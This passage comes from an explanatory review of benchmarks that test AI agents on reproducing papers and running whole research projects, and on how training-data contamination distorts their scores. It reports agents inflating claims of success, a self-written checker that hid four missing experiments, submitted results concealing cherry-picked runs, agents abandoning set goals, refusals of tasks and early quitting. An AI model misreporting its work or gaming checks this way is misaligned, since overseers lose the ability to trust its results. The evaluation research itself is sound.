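| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% |

Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (14%), and 71 papers were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. The top three agents' average scores are too close to rank them. The two Fable models refused 12% and 14% of the tasks, and Opus 5 took over, so the scores on those tasks reflect Opus 5's work. Sol graded its own work as well as its competitors', so its score deserves some extra caution.

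The agents scored lowest on the final stage. On average, the ten agents earned 63% of the points for setting up the scientific model, 62% for running it and 43% for showing that the results support the paper's claim. In one task, about a device that couples light into a chip, Astra received full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for the final stage. Among attempts that scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, only 17% counted as full reproductions.

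These results are what one would expect from the invented tree, and they show that the problem isn't limited to oddly chosen weights. The 90% threshold helps, but an agent can still pass without reproducing the main finding if that finding carries little weight. In the invented tree it carries 25% of the weight, so an agent that failed to reproduce it could score at most 75%. If it carried only 5%, the agent could still score 95%.

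Average scores ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science, so an agent's overall score is a weak predictor of how it would do on a paper from any one field.

### Grading only the final numbers

ReplicationBench avoids the problem by giving no credit for code or completed runs. Ye and colleagues divided 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, each with one or more numbers as its answer. Astrophysics suits this approach because much of the work is computer analysis of archived data. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268), take an expert a few minutes. One of the hardest, which would take weeks, requires the agent to write a program that calculates the gravitational forces between many particles, then measure the program's error.

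The original researchers set a tolerance for each number, and every number in a task has to fall within its tolerance. In the first tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 22%. It would have scored 39% if only its best attempt at each paper counted, so it could do many tasks that it didn't do reliably. Agents often stopped early, citing a lack of computing power, or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one.

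A score on ReplicationBench is easier to interpret than one on PaperBench, since a score of 22% means that the agent got about a fifth of the results right, averaged over papers. But the score doesn't show how close the agent came on the rest. Ye and colleagues had experts read the agents' records to find that out, work that a detailed rubric is meant to save.

### Replication on new data

ReplicatorBench covers 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. The new data met the criteria each team had set in advance for 20 claims, but not for the other 19. These criteria usually required a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An agent therefore can't safely assume that the published claim will hold up, as it can on CORE-Bench.

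The agent works in three stages. It first extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a plan, including its hypothesis and analysis, and carries it out. Finally, it compares its results with the original and decides whether the claim passes. An LLM judge grades most of the 3,128 checkpoints against the human team's documents.

Finding data was the weakest part. Of the 19 studies whose new data were available on the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 and all of them for three. Some of the misses may have been marked unfairly, because the grader accepts only the human team's sources, and another dataset might have worked just as well.

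GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%, and o3 did so on 26. An agent that always answered "criteria met" would match on 20. With so few claims, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The score also covers only part of a replication, because every agent received the right data after the search stage, along with existing analysis code. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, it agreed with the human teams less often.

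The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, the Center for Open Science announced that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which also hosts CORE-Bench, had accepted ReplicatorBench, so scores for newer agents should follow.

### When the original study is wrong

Suppose the main finding of the invented paper about image classifiers was wrong. Its authors had accidentally trained the new method on some of the test images, which is why it reached 85%. The agent didn't make this error, so its 80% is the correct figure. It still scores 62.5%, because the judge compares its results with the paper's. An agent that repeated the error would score 100%. So would one that kept changing the settings until it reached 85%, if the judge didn't notice.

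On a test like CORE-Bench, the agent would run the authors' code, get 85% and pass. That would be fair, since such a test checks only whether the code produces the published number. But the pass would not be evidence that the new method works.

It isn't clear how often real benchmarks penalise an agent for being right. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, 76 of the 400 attempts followed the paper's method faithfully and still missed the target. Some agents may have made subtle errors or been unlucky with random starting values or different hardware, and some of the papers may be wrong. No human had tried to reproduce the results on the same computers, so the study can't separate these causes. For seven papers, the settings in the authors' released files differed from those in the paper, so an agent that followed one source would contradict the other.

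The original work can contain errors. Starace and colleagues found that authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs, and wouldn't have earned full marks on PaperBench. In their re-analysis, Gao and Xiao also found no support for the conclusions of the two management studies.

Most benchmark designers choose studies that someone has already reproduced. For PaperBenchX, an expert first carried out each experiment with the same software, so flaws in the papers are unlikely to be the main reason for the agents' low scores. This makes the grading fairer, but it also excludes studies that fail to reproduce, so an agent that believes everything it reads is not penalized. An expert who follows a paper closely can also reproduce its mistakes.

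In ReplicatorBench, "criteria unmet" is the right answer for about half of the claims. REPRO-Bench, an earlier set of 112 social science papers, has agents examine a paper's data and code and rate its reproducibility on four levels. On both benchmarks, an agent can get credit for correctly disagreeing with a paper but not for disagreeing with the people who checked it, even though a human team's failed replication may itself be a fluke or contain an error.

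Giving agents credit whenever they report that a paper is wrong would create a new problem, because agents' reports about their own work are unreliable. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, agents reported 128 successful reproductions, while the LLM judge found 73 in total. One model reported 43 successes when it had 10, and another reported 19 when it had 27. The organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, told their LLM judge not to trust the agents' own verdicts. They also rechecked every agent's claim to have shown that a paper was wrong.

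## Testing whole research projects

In a reproduction task, the agent knows what result to aim for, but in a whole project it starts with a question and has to produce both the result and a report on it. Suppose the laboratory with the mice asks whether the drug makes liver cells burn fat or whether the treated mice simply ate less. The agent first has to plan which data could separate the two explanations and which analyses to run. If those data are missing, it has to change the plan. It also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to answer the question. Finally, it has to report what it actually did, including what failed.

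### Most steps done, few projects finished

Ai2's test suite, AstaBench, includes a whole-project benchmark, E2E-Bench, and a harder version, E2E-Bench-Hard. In E2E-Bench-Hard, the agent gets an idea for a study and must write working code and report the results, without extra help or a simplified task. In 2025, Ai2's best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the projects perfectly. These figures are compatible because an agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time gets all ten right in about 3% of attempts.

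A researcher who plans to check and repair the agent's work may care more about the step score, but one who wants to hand over the project and read the report needs to know the completion rate.

Whole-project scores rose substantially in Ai2's April 2026 update. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, 10.2 points (17%) above Opus 4.6, which implies scores of roughly 70% and 60%. Opus 4.7 took 54% more steps and cost 65% more. These scores include credit for parts of a project, and Ai2's announcement doesn't include a new completion rate.

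GPT-5.5 led the new models at coding, data analysis and literature work but did worse than Opus 4.7 on whole projects. This suggests that whole projects require abilities that tests of the separate stages don't measure. But a Claude model graded the projects, so bias towards another Claude model may have contributed to the gap. Ai2 had replaced the previous judge with one that is stricter about invented results and placeholder code, and rescored the older agents with the new judge.

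Completion rates are also low outside AstaBench. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20.

### Reaching a published finding again

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in June, has 40 tasks from ten fields, including astronomy, energy and neuroscience. Each task is based on a published paper. The agent gets the paper's question, the raw data and some related literature, but not the paper, and has to reach the paper's finding and write a report.

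In one task, the agent has estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes and must work out which masses are possible for a hypothetical, extremely light particle. Such particles would slow a black hole's spin, so a black hole that still spins fast rules out some masses. Experts divided the paper's results into weighted criteria. Summarising the black-hole data correctly carries 20% of the weight, and calculating which masses the data exclude carries 30%. For another criterion, the agent must set limits on how strongly the particles interact with each other.

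A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as strong as the paper's, and a higher score means it is stronger. Claude Code did best of the seven agents, with an average of 21.5. Taking the best agent's score on each task raises the average only to 24.6, so other agents did much better than Claude Code on few tasks. The laboratory also ran seventeen models in its own simple scaffold, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 20.7.

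*ResearchClawBench* groups most of the failures under three headings: experimental protocol mismatch (the agent uses a different procedure from the one in the criteria), evidence mismatch (it supports its claims with the wrong evidence) and missing scientific core (it leaves out the central result). The scoring is supposed to use the source paper as a comparison and allow agents to use other methods. But the criteria come from that paper's results, so some mismatches may be defensible alternatives, like the different methods that analysts choose for the same dataset.

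### Two results that seem to conflict

In REE, a benchmark from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat established expert solutions on 86% of 100 problems within 12 hours, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. A month earlier, Lee and colleagues published Into the Unknown, in which nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers. None of the papers met all the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check.

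Opus 5.5 was tested on both benchmarks, so stronger models in one of them can't fully explain the difference. Into the Unknown had no time limit, and the agents took about 14 hours per paper on average, so lack of time doesn't explain it either.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), another November benchmark, has agents build parts of an AI system and compares the results with software and models that human teams made. At least one agent beat the human baseline on five of the six tasks. One task was to write a program that serves a language model to users, with a score based on the money earned per hour of processor time. SGLang, an existing program for this job, earned $8.18, while GPT-6.1 Sol's program earned $9.70 and Opus 5.5's earned $11.52.

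The benchmark measures money, which doesn't show how long users waited. With the SGLang baseline, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 12 seconds to return the first piece of the answer. Opus 5.5's program cut this to about half a second, but GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled it to 24 seconds. Both programs beat the baseline on the benchmark's measure, although many users would find GPT-6.1 Sol's worse.

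### What the follow-up papers had to do

For Into the Unknown, ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, possible to do entirely on a computer and, in the scientist's view, worth publishing if done well. The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned these proposals and criteria into detailed instructions and rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits.

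In some of the 15 projects, the agent has to develop a better method, such as one that needs fewer random samples. About half are exploratory. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent has no single number to improve and must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

The agents had internet access and the original paper with its code and data. For six of the projects, they also had eight high-end graphics processors. They could read every condition in advance. When an agent stopped, the testers restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds, unless it judged the submission complete.

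Each submission consists of a paper, the code and the run logs. It has to pass an integrity check, include everything the instructions require and meet the scientist's standard for success. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed at least three times.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
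|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

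Only one of the 135 submissions was complete, and it came from Astra. In 128 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate. One required record is a timestamped plan, which the agent has to write before the evaluation runs. Without it, a reader can't tell a prediction from an explanation that the agent made up afterwards.

Missing files were one problem among several. The agent didn't follow the required method in 120 submissions, its analysis or explanation was inadequate in 104, and its results fell short of the scientist's targets in 83.

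Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that used the program's list of runs, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete without flagging the four missing experiments.

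In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method needed more data than the target allowed and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It wrote the paper around those results instead of returning to the method. Lee and colleagues criticize the agent for giving up on the goal it had been set, not for reporting a negative result, which is good practice.

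*OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave agents three hours for each of its research problems, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. When the testers made them continue, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven problems instead of two, and Sonnet 5.5 solved four instead of none, though most of Sonnet's attempts still stalled. In *Into the Unknown*, however, where agents typically worked for hours, an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

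### What an integrity check compares

The integrity check compares the paper with the record of the work. The most common failures in Into the Unknown came from three comparisons, and many submissions failed more than one:

| What the paper contains | What the judge compares it with | Submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the method | The code and the required procedure | 90 |
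| Reported numbers | The logs and result files | 85 |
| Claims to have done some work | Evidence that the work took place | 68 |

Suppose an agent studying the mice reports that 655 genes differ after correcting for processing day. According to its logs, 655 came from the run without the correction, and the corrected run gave 409. The paper fails the check, even though the agent calculated both numbers. If the agent had reported 655 and stated that it made no correction, that sentence would pass, although the analysis would be worse. Readers can therefore trust a passing paper's description of the work, but its conclusion could still be wrong.

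Mix-ups of this kind seem to be more common than invented numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The judge also rarely found signs of cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

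This makes the errors harder to catch automatically. A program that only checked whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In the mouse example, it would find 655 and pass the paper.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were fine, so a failure to certify is a reason for a person to check the claim, not evidence that it's false.

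The count of 114 failures depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 submissions, it passed twice as many as the original judge, Astra. Both judges ranked the groups of agents from different developers in the same order. This is some reassurance that Astra did not favor its own papers, which it had given the best results, but 30 submissions are too few to settle the ranking.

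The rule is also strict, because a paper that fails one criterion fails overall. Scientists' own papers might not all pass either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That check looked only for numbers that contradicted each other within a paper, so the rates aren't comparable.

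### Why agents can beat experts and still fail

When an agent tries to beat an existing solution, the criterion for success is clear. A faster program or a lower error is an improvement, even if the agent can't explain it. An agent writing a follow-up paper, however, has to establish a finding and argue for it. For example, if it reports how much noise an algorithm tolerates, it also needs the right comparisons and enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

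A measurable goal also lets the agent check during the run whether its work is improving. On *Singularity-Bench*, Opus 5.5 repeatedly tested its work against a stand-in measure that tracked the graded score. An agent with such a measure can try many ideas and discard the bad ones, losing little more than time. The agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the conditions but had no measure for most of them, so they had to judge for themselves whether they had met them. Fable 5's faulty checker shows how easily such judgments go wrong.

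The standard of comparison also matters, because an existing solution is harder to beat the more effort people have put into it. In *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote methods for simulating atoms with fewer calculations of the forces between them. On problems the agent hadn't seen, the standard methods needed 1.81 times as many calculations as the agent's.

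The study also compared some of the agent's methods with standard ones whose settings had been tuned for the task. In one set of three runs, each of the agent's methods for finding the path of a chemical reaction needed less than half as many calculations as the standard reference. Two of the three also beat the best tuned standard method, so the agent had made real improvements, but the third only matched it. Part of the lead over a standard method can therefore come from nobody having tuned the standard method's settings.

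Into the Unknown requires a submission to meet every one of the scientist's conditions, which accounts for some of the difference from REE. If meeting 90% of the conditions were enough, four of Astra's 15 papers would reach the scientist's standard, as would three each from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No human team attempted the follow-ups under the same rules, so nobody knows how often good scientists would meet every condition.

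Finally, a benchmark that measures only a solution's performance doesn't penalise a false account of how the agent found it, and such an account can hide a weak result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the InnovationEval case study, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that the rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Testing the final solution on new problems, as the atom-simulation study did, protects against mistaking lucky runs for real improvement.

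Human reviewers have seen the same split between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. Over six days it did substantial engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers. A second agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in similar ways on one of the two projects. The test was very small, and the reviewers had written the competing human papers, so they may have preferred their own approach. But it shows that the poor results in *Into the Unknown* aren't just a product of its LLM judge.

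### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has figures on work that its own researchers give to agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up in November, looked at where agents still do badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention:

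| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Using real tasks is an advantage over a benchmark, but the set of tasks isn't fixed. Researchers who learn what agents are good at may give them more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI gives a similar warning. If researchers instead began handing over harder problems, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement.

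Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The 25% figure is surprising because two agents in *Singularity-Bench* beat SGLang at similar work, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. The gap may arise because the benchmark rewards one number that the agent can keep improving, while code for a company's own systems has to meet many requirements at once.

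People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The success rates therefore apply to project tasks that a researcher has already decided are worth doing.

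## Contamination of training data

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the task, the answer or the study behind it. An agent that reaches a published finding may then have remembered it instead of working it out from the data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how a model can also find an answer while searching the web during the test. That depends on what the agent can access in a particular run, not on the model's training.

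### Degrees of exposure

A model could have seen more or less of the mouse task in training:

| What the model saw | In the mouse task | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its answer | The question, together with "412" | Everything |
| The source paper | The laboratory's paper, which reports 412 genes | The result and the method |
| The dataset and public analyses of it | A blog post that works through the same two files | That processing day matters, and perhaps a similar number |
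| The general finding | A review article on the drug's effects on the liver | Roughly what to expect |

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies a model's exposure to test material by the safeguard that fails to prevent it. Its main point is that keeping test questions secret protects only against exposure to the questions themselves. The model may still have read the paper that a question is about.

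They also describe two less obvious kinds of exposure. A question that asks for a prediction, such as which gene will turn out to cause a disease, tests recall instead if the model has trained on text published after the discovery. A model may also have trained on so many similar problems that it solves a new one by following the usual pattern, then fails when someone adds an irrelevant detail.

### When prior knowledge counts as cheating

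A model's score can't be trusted if the model has memorised the answers. Other kinds of exposure are harder to judge, because human scientists have read the literature too. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, defends its questions by arguing that some exposure to a paper doesn't amount to understanding it, for a person or a model. An agent that already knows the relevant papers is also more useful to a physicist who asks it for a calculation.

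People use these scores to predict how agents will do on problems nobody has solved, where there is no answer to remember. If an agent names the right gene because the paper was in its model's training data, the score is not evidence that the agent could have found the gene without it. Angulo and colleagues similarly count prior access as contamination when it lets a system earn its score by some means other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

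How much a model gains from having trained on a paper depends on what the benchmark gives the agent. PaperBench provides the paper, so a model trained on it gains little, although one trained on the paper's original code could gain a lot. ResearchClawBench withholds the paper, so training on it can reveal the result the agent is supposed to reach.

An agent's use of general knowledge is mostly legitimate. Knowing that laboratories often process samples on different days is expertise that will also help with the next dataset, whereas remembering that this laboratory processed most of its treated mice on the second day will help only with this one.

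### MLE-bench's checks

OpenAI made an early attempt to measure contamination in *MLE-bench* (2024), its set of Kaggle competitions, where winning solutions are often public.

The team first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model (the model before it was trained to act as an assistant) was with each competition. They defined familiarity as the average probability the model gave to each successive piece of text on the competition's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts. If memorizing these pages had raised GPT-4o's scores, it should have scored higher on more familiar competitions, but the team found no correlation between familiarity and score.

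*When Agents Train Algorithms* describes an experiment in which all 75 competition descriptions were rewritten to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of the original competitions and 8.4% of the disguised ones. A plagiarism detector also compared the agents' code with the top 50 human submissions, and GPT-4o searched the agents' logs for forbidden downloads. Neither check found any cheating.

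These results are weaker than they look, because GPT-4o won medals in only about six competitions, so any effect of memorization would have been hard to detect. The plagiarism check also can't detect a borrowed strategy if the agent has written new code for it. The team did not claim that its findings would hold for later models, and it had seen GPT-4's base model continue the data table of one well-known Kaggle competition when given the first few rows. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* has since listed a top score of 77.78%, from an agent that combines four newer models, and the 2024 checks don't measure how much those models remember.

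### Comparing older and newer tasks

Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If a model does better on studies published before its cutoff than on later ones, memorization may be the reason.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, made this comparison with 30 findings about how language models behave. The agent gets a question, such as how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information appears, and has to design and run its own experiments. An LLM judge compares its conclusions with the paper's, and the score is an F1. GPT-5 got these averages:

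| Difficulty | Papers from before the cutoff | Papers from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

Over all tasks, GPT-5 averaged about 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones. Memory may explain some of this gap, but the older group also had more easy tasks (a third, compared with one in twelve of the newer ones). If both groups had the same mix of difficulties, the gap would be about 7 points, nearly all of it from the medium tasks. Another model, o4-mini, did slightly better on the newer medium tasks than on the older ones.

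The team finds no sign of a strong effect but concedes that the groups are too small and the cutoff dates too approximate to rule one out. The comparison can also miss contamination if a preprint made a finding public before the paper's official date.

### Asking for the answer without the data

In a closed-book run, the model gets the question but no data, tools or search. Huang and colleagues used closed-book runs to check which published formulas the models could reproduce from memory. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts had the right structure. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by every model and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

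Knowing a formula didn't help the models beat the published fit when they worked with the data. For the 11 formulas that every model knew, the models clearly beat the published fit 12% of the time and roughly matched it 49% of the time. For the 46 that none knew, they beat it 36% of the time and matched it 16% of the time. The models may have used the formula they remembered instead of looking for a better one. Well-known formulas may also be harder to improve.

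*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) used closed-book runs to check whether models remembered the answers to its 52 tasks, which come from the records of real laboratories. In a normal run, the agent designs experiments, and a second agent plays the laboratory, replying with recorded measurements or calculations based on them. In the closed-book runs, which allowed no experiments or tools, Opus 5.5 recalled none of the laboratories' conclusions and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one. Opus 5.5 worked out the answers to two tasks without data, so a correct closed-book answer doesn't always mean the model remembered it.

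A model that fails to recall a finding from a bare question may still recognise the study once it has the files, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a task is uncontaminated. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that none of five models could describe any of ten recent papers from the title alone, but still lists residual memorisation as a limitation.

Some designers remove questions that models can answer closed-book. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, removed those that at least two of three models got right. *RECON* points out that the same models are then bound to score low closed-book on the remaining questions, so that score isn't an independent check.

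### Changing the facts

A tester can also change the correct answer and see whether the agent follows the evidence. Wan and Zhu left the agent's starting material unchanged but altered what the experiments would show. An agent relying on memory would still give the original laboratory's answer. In eight of the ten altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new results. In one of the other two, it followed only their direction, and in the other it fitted them but the agent hadn't verified it.

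*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) had a similar result after reversing five well-known relationships in an ecology dataset. The discoveries that held up on new data followed the reversed patterns.

In these tests, the agents followed the evidence when it conflicted with their memory. The tests can't measure how much memory helps on the original tasks, where the two agree.

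Altered data can also contain traces of the original. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changes data on gene activity in single cells, for example by swapping two genes. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. The designers now write every file, altered or not, with the same program to remove such clues.

A drop in score is harder to interpret than a change of answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 software tasks with their scores on slightly modified versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have overfitted to the originals, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known never to have seen the originals would help distinguish these explanations, but such a model is hard to find.

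### Verbatim recall and marker strings

The clearest sign of contamination is a model writing out test material it was not given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for this by giving base models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other test questions with their answers, sometimes in the original order and once with the original's spelling mistake. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 34.6% of the main set of GPQA, the science exam. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

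Agents can also reveal knowledge of hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the instructions don't give. Textbooks cover vocal ranges, so the model could have guessed them. But an LLM judge found that K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only one.

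Verbatim tests miss anything a model has learned but doesn't reproduce word for word, including most of what it knows from source papers. Developers may also block recitation. OpenAI couldn't test Gemini 1.5 Pro on *MLE-bench* because Google's system kept blocking the model's output as recitation.

A benchmark's designers can make copies easier to trace by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the marker and delete the files that contain it, and auditors can test whether a model has memorized it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that few benchmarks have followed BIG-bench, an older collection of language tasks, in using one. Searching for the marker also misses web pages that quote a question without it.

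### Designs that try to prevent contamination

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to avoid contamination by using recent papers. They chose five papers, with 39 sub-tasks in total, from 1,387 that 2025 machine-learning conferences had singled out. The agent gets each paper's data, grading scripts and older methods for comparison, but not the paper's new method, and has to invent one that beats the older ones. Its web search excludes pages from after October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses connected with the papers.

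An agent running on GPT-5 beat the best older method in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. To test how much knowing the hidden method would help, the team also gave the agent a short description of the idea. On two of the tasks, the agent built a working version but still scored below the older methods. Remembering the paper's main idea might therefore not have been enough for GPT-5 to beat them. There was only one such run per task, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same description.

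This protection didn't cover GPT-5.2, which Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested, in Codex. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives that model's cutoff as August 31, 2025, after all the conferences had taken place. Codex averaged 62% of the published methods' scores, compared with 39% for GPT-5. But it also had a different scaffold and twice the time and money, so the comparison can't show whether memory helped.

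*Proof of Time* instead asks models to predict events from after their training cutoff. The agent works offline with records from before a set date, January 2025 for most models. It predicts, for example, which of four new papers will be cited most or what level of award a paper will receive, and later records provide the answers. These questions don't test whether an agent can carry out research. *Proof of Time* also had to leave out one conference because its papers were too new to have many citations, and it acknowledges that citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality.

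The team also asked the models about awards for older papers, which they could have read about in training. Seven of the eleven models did better on the new papers, although memory should have made the old ones easier. GPT-5.2 scored 3.5% on the old papers and 28.7% on the new ones. Random guessing among the four award levels would average 25%, so something other than memory must have lowered its score on the old papers, perhaps a different mix of awards in the two groups.

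A benchmark's owner can also keep the tasks private, but then other researchers have to take the tasks and the scores on trust. Replacing the tasks regularly keeps the benchmark open but makes scores harder to compare over time. An agent that scores 60% on this year's tasks isn't necessarily better than one that scored 55% on last year's, because the new tasks may be easier.

*Excess Separability* proposes holding back a random part of the tasks when a benchmark is released. Random selection makes the two parts about equally hard, so if a model later does better on the public part, contamination is the likely reason. This would work well for a large set of questions, but a research benchmark with 20 long tasks would have so few in each part that only a very large difference would show.

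### Correcting a score

Suppose a share $c$ of a benchmark's tasks is contaminated, and the agent succeeds on a proportion $m$ of those tasks and $a$ of the rest. Its overall score is

$$S = (1-c)a + cm, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{S - cm}{1-c}.$$

For example, an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, so $S = 0.60$. If 20 of the tasks are contaminated ($c = 0.2$) and it solves 19 of them ($m = 0.95$), it has solved 41 of the 80 clean tasks. Its clean score $a$ is about 0.51. The result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

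| Contaminated share $c$ | Clean score if $m = 0.75$ | Clean score if $m = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Testers rarely know $c$, because most developers don't publish their training data. Statistical detectors, which infer $c$ from a model's behaviour, are unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied three leading methods to 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 tests.

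Small benchmarks make detection harder still. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that a detector can reliably find among $n$ tasks:

$$c_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the detector's average readings for seen and unseen tasks, in standard deviations. The formula assumes a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches contamination 80% of the time. If $e$ is 0.5, about half of 100 tasks, or 16% of 1,000, would have to be contaminated for the test to reach these rates. These figures are rough because Shihab and colleagues found the approximation inaccurate for small samples. Even so, they show that a report of "no evidence of contamination" may mean only that the test was weak.

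Measuring $m$ is just as difficult, because the tester must first know which tasks are contaminated. The value of $m$ also depends on what the model saw. A model that has memorised the answers might have an $m$ close to 1, while the hint experiment in *ResearchGym* suggests that knowing only a paper's main idea may add little. If the contaminated tasks are older and easier than the rest, the agent would have done better on them even without memory, so $a$ would underestimate its ability on the whole set.

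*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids estimating $m$ by marking as wrong every task that a model recited. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among four models. This correction may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100% to 3.7% because it recited all but six of the 164 problems, and it solved those six. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved about 86% of the questions it hadn't recited, compared with 91% overall. Either the model can solve most of these problems without having memorized them, or the ones it didn't recite were also in its training data.

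## Answers the agent can reach during the test

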